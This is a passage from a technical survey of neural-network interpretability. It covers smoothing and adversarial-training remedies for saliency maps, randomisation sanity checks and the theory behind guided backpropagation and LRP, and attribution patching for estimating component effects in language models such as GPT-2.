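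Their second measure, the explanation gap, is the squared difference between the network's gradient and the gradient of the substitute that an explanation method implicitly uses, summed over the data. The substitute is rarely available, so they instead report how much the method changes the expected frequency. The table shows the results for Imagenette, multiplied by 10⁴. The last method, Grad-CAM, builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer.

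| Method | EF, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | EF, softplus | Gap, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's maps about a quarter smoother but introduced a gap of 0.104. Training with softplus at β = 0.9 nearly halved the expected frequency, and the gap was zero by definition because a plain gradient always describes the network it comes from. However, when the researchers let training run until accuracy levelled off, the smoother networks finished with lower accuracy.

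The practical version of the gap also doesn't detect some obvious errors. Rotating a map by 90 degrees would attribute the prediction to the wrong pixels, but the measured gap would be zero because the expected frequency wouldn't change. A large gap shows that a method has changed the map's texture, but a map can be unfaithful even when the gap is small.

The results are weaker for larger models. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency only from 0.263 to 0.247 in a pretrained ResNet-50, and from 0.222 to 0.221 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. When the researchers trained that transformer from scratch on Imagenette, the expected frequency was 0.248 with the smooth activation GELU and 0.239 with ReLU, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Smoother activations are therefore a reasonable remedy for speckle in plain convolutional networks, but there is little evidence so far that they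 help in transformers.

### Adversarial training and blurred features

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a smoothing block. At each step of adversarial training, an inner search alters the training pictures, within a small limit, to maximize the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered pictures. The smoothing block, placed after the first part of the network, blurs its feature maps with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original features.

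They tested 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions of the network classified correctly. One measure, relative output stability, is the largest relative change in the map per unit of change in the class scores, taken over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. A manipulated picture would score very badly on it, because its map changes a lot while its output hardly changes. They measured faithfulness as the drop in performance after removing the highest-ranked pixels. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps.

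| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Output instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial and blur | 80.3% | 66.8% | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 2.55 | 0.23 |
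| | Adversarial and blur | 80.8% | 53.9% | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial and blur | 66.6% | 13.5% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under random image noise, and that adding blurring made them more stable still. But adversarial training worsened output stability on every dataset. Blurring recovered most of that loss on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training remained the most stable on all three, so the paper overstates the result when it says that blurring restores output stability. The researchers didn't train a network with blurring alone, so the separate effect of the blur is unknown.

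In the human study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated maps for 20 images without knowing which network had produced them. On a five-point scale, the average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring added. Trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the blurred network's map the easiest to understand.

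The trust ratings are a reason for caution. On both datasets in the study, cleaner maps led people to put the most trust in a network that was about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the one they trusted least.

### Choosing a defence

| Remedy | Cost in accuracy | What the map describes | Extra computation | Strongest test against manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus after training | None | A substitute network | None beyond the usual backward pass | Attack aimed at the smoothed map |
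| SmoothGrad | None | The network averaged over noisy inputs | 10 to 50 passes per map | Attack aimed at the smoothed map |
| Weight decay | A gain of 3 points if moderate, a loss of 4 if strong | The network in use | Almost none | Random noise |
| Softplus and a Hessian penalty in training | About half a point to 2 points | The network in use | Extra backward passes in training | Random noise |
| Adversarial training and blur | 10 to 30 points | The network in use | 20 to 40 extra passes per training step | Small changes with no target map |

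For an existing model, softplus is the quickest way to check whether a map persists after smoothing, and SmoothGrad is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled. Someone training a new convolutional network can start with moderate weight decay and a small Hessian penalty. The drawbacks of adversarial training are hard to justify for the maps alone, though it may be worthwhile if the predictions themselves need protection from attack.

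None of these methods can prove that a particular map is genuine. If someone had a reason and an opportunity to alter the picture, testing the map on the original network is safer. Covering the highlighted region should lower the network's score more than covering an equally large region that the map ranks low. If it doesn't, the map is a poor guide to that prediction, whether or not anyone tampered with the picture.

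## Testing whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned

A saliency map can be sharp and stable without depending on anything the network learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network, and its output can easily be mistaken for an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, on a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays. Replacing all the network's weights with random numbers left the map looking virtually the same.

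### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the map from the trained network with the map from a copy that has random weights. The weights are randomised all at once, then layer by layer from the output to the input, and finally one layer at a time with the others left intact.

The second test trains the same architecture twice, once with the correct labels and once after shuffling the labels among the training images. The network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, and it reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a saliency map looks the same for both networks, it doesn't depend on the relationship between images and labels.

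They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were rank correlations, one between the signed scores and one between their absolute values. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients, which here record the direction of edges in each part of a picture and are unrelated to the network's derivatives. As a check, they compared the saliency maps of 50 photographs against random noise, and every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero.

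The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
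| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the test with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues stated a SmoothGrad result only for the test with shuffled labels, in which the maps changed substantially.

Their finding that guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised was too strong. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical when early layers changed. The maps Sixt et al. produced still did not change when they randomised the last layer, which is a failure because that layer decides the class.

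### How the picture gets into the map

Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a drawing are white and the rest are black. If we multiply the white pixels by two unrelated sets of random numbers, half of them negative, the absolute values of the two results have a rank correlation of 0.98, because their zeros are in the same places. The correlation between the signed values is about zero. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied real inputs by random numbers and found that the structure of the input dominated the result, especially when most of the picture was blank.

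This explains the mixed result for gradient times input and integrated gradients. Their maps get their outline from the picture and their signs from the network, so whether they pass depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply from Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes when the maps are signed.

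Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested integrated gradients with and without multiplying by (x − x′). For an Inception network, the map without this factor looked random from the third step of randomisation onward, and its SSIM with the original map was about half that of the full version. They also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Both versions of the map changed as soon as they randomised the first layer, and the median similarity was close to zero. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their scores, so positive and negative parts cancel and little of the input's structure remains. But BERT is also a different kind of network from Inception, so the comparison doesn't isolate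 the effect of text.

Even in an untrained convolutional network, a plain gradient can outline the objects in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge the pattern of active ReLUs differs from its surroundings, so the derivatives differ too. The outline therefore comes from the picture and the architecture, even if the nine weights are random.

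### Why guided backpropagation copies the picture

Let z be the input to a ReLU and r the gradient that reaches the ReLU from the layer above. The ordinary backward pass lets r through if z is positive. Guided backpropagation lets it through only if z and r are both positive.

Guided backpropagation does not always give the slope of the function. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 1 at x = 0.5, but the gradient that reaches the ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients at ReLUs, so it returns 0. For positive x, we can write the same function as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2 the slope is 0, but guided backpropagation keeps the 1 from the first term, blocks the −1 from the second and returns 1.

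Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why the resulting maps look so good. Take a network with one layer of random filters and a small patch y of the picture. A filter w responds to the patch if w · y is positive. The filters that respond point in many directions, but on average they lean toward y, because the ones that point away are off. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, a filter's average contribution, counting zero when it is off, is

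(c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

This is a copy of the patch, rescaled to a fixed length. The gradient sums the active filters, each multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class score. These weights are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the terms with negative weights, so the copies add up and the map resembles the picture regardless of which class score it is supposed to explain.

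Guided backpropagation copies the picture well only if the network has many filters relative to the patch size. For 3 × 3 patches in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that at most about a thousand filters would be needed to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the whole picture, and guided backpropagation produced only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even when they shrank the picture to 64 × 64 pixels, a network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

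Training changes which parts of the image appear in the saliency map, because trained filters respond to some patterns, such as edges, and ignore others. One experiment tested which layers matter by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights.

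The guided map therefore depends on which features the convolutional layers learned to detect, but hardly on how the network uses them to choose a class. Another experiment confirmed this, using a photograph of a panda altered slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

### Backward rules that lose the later layers

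Sixt and colleagues found a similar failure in several other methods that change the backward pass, including common versions of LRP. One widely used rule passes a unit's score down to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every input to a multiple of the same vector.

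For example, suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its score to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. One layer down, the first unit receives 0.70 of the total score if it all started at the first unit, and 0.40 if it started at the second. After five such layers, those shares are 0.572 and 0.570. The scores then barely depend on where they started, which in a classifier is the class being explained. Computing a gradient also involves multiplying matrices, but these have both positive and negative entries and don't converge in this way.

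To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the scores at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both back through the network and compared the results. For nearly all the altered rules, the cosine similarity between the two results reached at least 0.99. In a network with only six layers, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. They also compared the maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 photographs. The methods that converged had an SSIM very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

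DeepLIFT was the only altered rule that passed. It tracks positive and negative scores separately but lets each influence the other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, it converged too. RectGrad failed, even though it did best in Kim and colleagues' retraining comparison. Guided backpropagation also failed, but the matrix theorem doesn't cover it, because its treatment of negative gradients makes the backward pass nonlinear.

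A more recent theory covers both kinds of failure. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that in a random network with one large hidden layer, any backward rule that removes negative contributions in a certain way returns approximately the input. These rules include guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only version of LRP. Several of these methods end by multiplying the map by the input, but the maps still resembled the picture when Zheng and colleagues left out that step. They argue that such maps show which information from the input the network uses, rather than how much each pixel matters. This is reasonable for a trained network, but the same rules also return the picture when the network is untrained.

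### Noise passes the test

Failing one of these tests shows that something is wrong with a map, but passing shows much less. For example, an explanation method could combine all of a network's weights into a single number, seed a random number generator with it, and return the output as a map. The same network would always get the same map, but changing even one weight would give an unrelated one. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the rank correlation between the two maps would typically be within about 0.003 of zero. This method would pass both the random-weight test and the shuffled-label test perfectly, although it never uses the picture.

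Shattered gradients can pass the randomisation test for the same reason. In the ten composed tent maps, the slope at x = 0.3005 is −1,024. Increasing the two weights that multiply x in the first map by 0.1% changes the slope to about 1,025. A gradient that changes sign after such a small change in the weights will change when they are randomised, but it still describes the network's behaviour only within a tiny distance of x.

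Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM favours noise. For two maps A and B, the part of SSIM that compares patterns in a window is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the fraction almost zero. A method that correctly keeps some structure after randomisation has a positive covariance and gets a worse score.

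They compared this with a test on the trained network, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three architectures. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred versions, one after another, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found influential regions much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though guided backpropagation did worse than all three on the randomisation test. These results need some caution, because several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP and because blurring is an imperfect test. Removing an object's outlines would probably hurt most classifiers, so a map that traces outlines could do well without describing this classifier in particular. Still, the disagreement between the tests shows that a map that changes more under randomisation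 isn't necessarily a better explanation.

Randomising the weights can also add noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. For full integrated gradients on their Inception network, it rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million during randomisation. They suggest that random weights made the function less smooth. Infidelity fell significantly when they replaced ReLU with softplus and max pooling with LogSumExp, a smooth approximation of the maximum. However, infidelity grows with the square of the output's scale, so larger outputs may explain part of the rise. The lower infidelity was also measured on the modified network rather than the original.

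### What randomising from the top leaves in place

Most randomisation tests start at the output, so the early layers keep their trained weights for many steps. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the later weights are. Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. In their LRP maps, faces, hats and the outline of a fish kept their scores, while water and grass still had scores near zero. A faithful method should give this kind of result, since the network still doesn't respond to the water and grass.

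Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the layers above them are randomized. Suppose two equal-sized groups of inputs feed a unit through random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. By the paper's theorem, if the first group's contribution to the unit's sum is positive, the second group's contribution has about a 3% chance of being at least as large. Bright regions in the last intact layer will therefore usually still dominate the map.

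In residual networks, randomising a layer also leaves the skip connections intact. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The map hardly changed either, as it should have, because the network was still computing much the same function. Anyone who runs this test should therefore record how much the output changes at each step.

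They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but that it shouldn't rank methods that pass.

### The picture and the network affect the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be right for a trained network and also match the map from a random network. Similar maps therefore don't show that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and designed tasks where the maps for trained and random networks should differ.

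In the simplest task, researchers deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and one with random weights. In the next task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Finally, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Both methods highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

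These results rule out the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training, but they don't contradict Nie and colleagues. Each network had learned to ignore one of the objects, and convolutional layers can learn to filter out an object that is irrelevant to the task. A harder test would compare the espresso and baboon maps from a single network that recognises both. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from a few examples.

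Results from one network may not carry over to another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They looked at maps for 15 detections and scored how clearly each method's maps changed when the weights were randomized.

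| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad didn't change any score. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. But guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the score of 7 for guided backpropagation on that detector is the ordinary gradient's score. In Faster R-CNN, the guided maps developed a checkerboard pattern after randomisation, which raised their SSIM even though the pattern had moved. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe this detector as failing the test but write elsewhere that all the methods pass, which shows why it helps to choose a threshold in advance.

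### Tests where the right answer is known

If a researcher builds the data so that only one part of each image can determine the class, they can check whether a saliency map highlights that part. Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind by adding an uninformative patch of noise to CIFAR-10 images.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images from two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other always contained the same square pattern. Their networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of the predictions, so the networks relied on the digit.

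The gradient maps highlighted both the block with the digit and the block without it. Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, because the map for one picture also marks places where useful features appear in other pictures. When they trained new networks on pictures where the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. Maps from adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit even when its position varied.

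The plain gradient passes the randomisation tests and fails this one. Yet it may still be describing the network correctly, as a simplified version of the data shows. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. The function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest. This is the true slope, since a signal in any of the five positions would change the output. It just doesn't show which position produced the output for this input. Gradient times input does, because the other four numbers are zero. In the block pictures it would have no such advantage, since the square pattern isn't blank.

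Shah and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in very wide networks with one hidden layer. The training problem has a solution whose gradient has equal size in every position that could hold the signal and is zero everywhere else. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training produced this kind of gradient, while adversarial training produced gradients that highlighted the position holding the signal in each input.

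They also tested ordinary photographs, for which nobody knows the correct explanation. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever they kept less than 40% of the picture. With adversarial training, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the block test, because a new network may use pixels that the original one ignored, and the shape of the region left after masking can itself reveal the class.

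### Running the tests

The cheapest test needs no random weights at all, and the most expensive one needs a second round of training.

1. Choose a threshold and decide how to process the maps before looking at any results. Keep both the signed scores and the version that people will see, which often shows absolute values.
2. Compute maps for two different classes, preferably on a picture that contains both objects. If they are nearly identical, the map doesn't explain why the network chose one class over the other.
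3. Randomise the network from the output down, and then separately from the input up, with at least five sets of random weights. Include the biases and batch normalisation values. Shuffling each layer's own weights keeps them at a realistic size. At every step, record how much the class scores change.
4. Compare the maps by rank correlation, with and without signs. SSIM is a useful addition for photographs, but a regular pattern can raise it and noise can lower it. A signed correlation close to −1 counts as similar, because randomising the last layer sometimes just reverses every sign, as Sixt and colleagues found.
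5. Compute the same correlations for two copies of the picture that differ by a little noise, and for two unrelated pictures. The first should be high and the second low. A linear classifier is an exception, because its gradient is the same for every picture.
6. Add a feature with a known role to some training data, such as a shape that determines the class in half of the pictures and means nothing in the rest, and check that the map highlights it only where it matters.
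7. If there is enough computing power, train a copy on shuffled labels and compare its maps too.

The fifth step detects the noise problem. Suppose the maps from the trained and random networks have a correlation of 0.05. If the maps for two nearly identical copies of the picture have a correlation of 0.8, the method is stable and its maps depend on the weights. If those maps also have a correlation of only 0.05, the method would have passed with any weights. The generator that ignores the picture can be identified because it returns the same map for a dog and a car.

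If the rank correlation stays high for absolute values but not for signed scores, as with integrated gradients on photographs, then only the signs depend on the learned weights, and a map of absolute values hides them. Repeating the comparison without multiplying by the input is also useful, because any outline that then disappears came from the picture.

| Result | What one can say |
|---|---|
| The map stays the same with all weights random, on a picture with several objects | The map doesn't depend on what this network learned, so it is no use for finding faults in the network |
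| The map stays the same on a picture with only one object | Nothing yet, because both networks may highlight the only thing there |
| The map stays the same after randomising one layer, and so do the class scores | Nothing yet, because the network has hardly changed |
| The map changes only when the early layers change | The map shows which patterns the early layers detect, but not how the network chose the class |
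| The map changes, but it also changes between nearly identical pictures | The map may be noise |
| The map changes and is stable between nearly identical pictures | The map depends on the learned weights, though it may still highlight the wrong pixels |
| The map also highlights the added feature only where it matters | The method works for this kind of feature in this kind of network |

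## Estimating the effect of internal components with attribution patching

The tests so far concerned scores for parts of an input. Researchers studying language models more often ask which internal components produced an answer, which they can test directly by changing one component at a time and rerunning the model. Attribution patching estimates the results of all these reruns from a single gradient. It extrapolates linearly from one activation to another, so it can fail in the same ways as a saliency map, and in a few others.

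A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information between positions, feed-forward layers transform the information at each position, and both add their results to the stream. At the last position, the model converts the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next.

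### Patching one activation at a time

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, chooses between two names. Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right.

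Activation patching compares this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which Mary gives the bag, so that the right answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In 2023, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the method to this pair as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
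3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a single head's output, with its saved clean value. The later layers recompute as usual.
4. Record how much the metric changed. This is the effect of the activation.

If the metric is −3 on the corrupted prompt and patching one head raises it to −1, the effect of that head is 2.

The two prompts have the same language, grammar and names, so most of what the model computes about these is the same in both runs. The runs differ in the information about which name occurs twice. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one position at a time and found that this information was at the giver's name in the early layers and moved to the last word around layers 7 and 8. A single pair of prompts can still give a misleading result, because GPT-2 small favours "John" by about one logit regardless of the sentence, which is a third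 of the total difference. Averaging over prompt pairs with the names swapped removes this bias.

Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the model needs that activation to produce the answer, while patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one is enough to recover it, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

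### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Each of these measurements needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Nanda replaced them with a straight-line approximation. The model runs once on each prompt and saves its activations. One backward pass then gives the derivative of the metric M with respect to every activation in the run that receives the patch. For each activation a,

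estimate = (a_source − a_run) · ∂M/∂a

where a_run is the activation in the run that receives the patch, a_source is its value in the other run, and the derivatives are those at a_run. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If a patch would change a head's output by (−1, 1) and the derivatives are (−0.4, 0.9), the estimate is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. This is the same idea as gradient times input, except that the comparison is with another prompt instead of with zero.

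A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes, which reduces computation for GPT-2 XL about 30,000-fold. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together and then patch individual positions only for the important heads. The need for a shortcut grows with model size. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

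The attribution patching estimates for the heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the layer's whole attention output. Estimates from different layers can't be added this way, because patching an early head also changes what later heads compute.

### Why the direction of the patch matters

Suppose a component's activation a feeds the one-kink function M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), and a is 2 in one run and 0 in the other.

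| Patch | Slope at the start | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a from 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The actual changes are equal and opposite, but the estimate misses the effect in one direction and doubles it in the other.

Missing an effect is a more serious error than overestimating one. Nanda recommended using attribution patching to find candidates, which researchers then check with real patches. These checks expose overestimates, but researchers never check a component whose estimated effect is zero. This suggests patching into the run where the component has a nonzero gradient. However, some components may have zero gradient in the clean run and others in the corrupted run, so one direction may not suit them all. On the indirect-object task with Pythia-12B, *AtP* reports notably worse estimates for patches from clean into corrupted than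 for the reverse, and offers no satisfactory explanation.

Computing both directions takes only one more backward pass. If the two estimates for a component differ greatly in size, it is worth running a real patch on that component. Both estimates may still be correct, because the true effects can also differ in a full model, as with the two heads that can each supply the answer. The estimates can also agree when both are wrong. If the metric follows a smooth step that is flat at both ends, both estimates are close to zero even when the patch crosses the whole step.

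### Why small activations are easier to estimate

Nanda compared the estimates with the effects of real patches in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for the outputs of heads, for their queries and keys (which determine where a head attends), and for their values (which carry the information it copies). They also agreed for most whole layers, but not for the residual stream or the first feed-forward layer.

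Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works best for changes that are small relative to the whole residual stream. Before each layer, LayerNorm rescales the stream to a fixed length. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so patching it barely changes the stream's direction. Replacing the whole stream can change that direction completely.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, and the stream starts at (1, 0). The derivative there ignores any change along the stream's direction and keeps only the perpendicular part. If a patch moves the stream to (0, 1), the estimate is (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), because it adds the new content without removing the old. If a patch moves the stream only to (1, 0.1), the estimate is (1, 0.1) and the true result is (0.995, 0.0995), an error of about 0.005. The error comes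 from smooth curvature rather than a kink, and it occurs even at the end of the network, where Nanda had expected near-perfect estimates because the remaining steps are otherwise almost linear.

Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant during the backward pass, which gives exactly (0, 1) in the first example. But *AtP* shows that this change often makes the estimates worse for small patches. For example, shrinking the stream from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0) has no effect after normalisation. The ordinary derivative predicts this correctly, but treating the length as constant predicts a fall of 10%. According to the paper's analysis, treating the length as constant usually helps when the patch turns the stream by more than 60 degrees.

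Attribution patching's errors at the first feed-forward layer need a different explanation. Nanda thinks that in GPT-2 small this layer mostly extends the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so a point halfway between two of them may have no meaning for later layers, and a slope measured at one is of little use for predicting the effect of switching to the other. *RelP* (2025) later found that attribution patching was inaccurate in the same two places in GPT-2 small.

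### Poor estimates can still find a circuit

An edge is the contribution of one component's output to another component's input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimated the effect of every edge, ranked the edges by the absolute value of that estimate and kept the top ones as a circuit. They compared the results with circuits from earlier research on three tasks: the indirect-object task, completing Python documentation and predicting a later date. ACDC, the method used for comparison, removes edges step by step and tests each removal with a real patch. Attribution patching recovered the circuits better on two tasks, while ACDC with a different metric did better on the third.

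Yet the estimates themselves explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) on the documentation task, which uses a small model. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took as a sign that the method makes effects look twice as large as they are. But a weak correlation can produce such a slope by itself, because the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here the correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had about the same standard deviation.

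Six imaginary edges show how poor estimates can still select the right circuit:

| Edge | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here R² is 0.29 and the slope is 0.54, close to the published values, but keeping the top three edges gives exactly the right circuit. This works because the estimates only have to put the important edges above the cut-off. The comparison with earlier circuits is also a loose test because circuits found by hand are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues point out.

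The largest overestimates came from edges that start at the embeddings. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved such an edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the change. This attention-only model has no feed-forward units, so ReLU kinks cannot be the cause. They suspect that blends of two embeddings are unusual inputs for the model. They also found that running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept improved the result, and they recommend using attribution patching first and then ACDC.

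*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says it is still unclear whether attribution patching and its improved versions are accurate enough. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives 2026 figures for models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model | Indirect object | Greater-than | Factual recall |
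|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

In the four models with error figures for both factual recall and other tasks, factual recall has the highest error. But the researchers corrupted the factual-recall and greater-than prompts by inserting a random token, whereas they swapped a name in the indirect-object prompts. The random token may therefore explain part of the difference in error. Larger models did not consistently have higher error.

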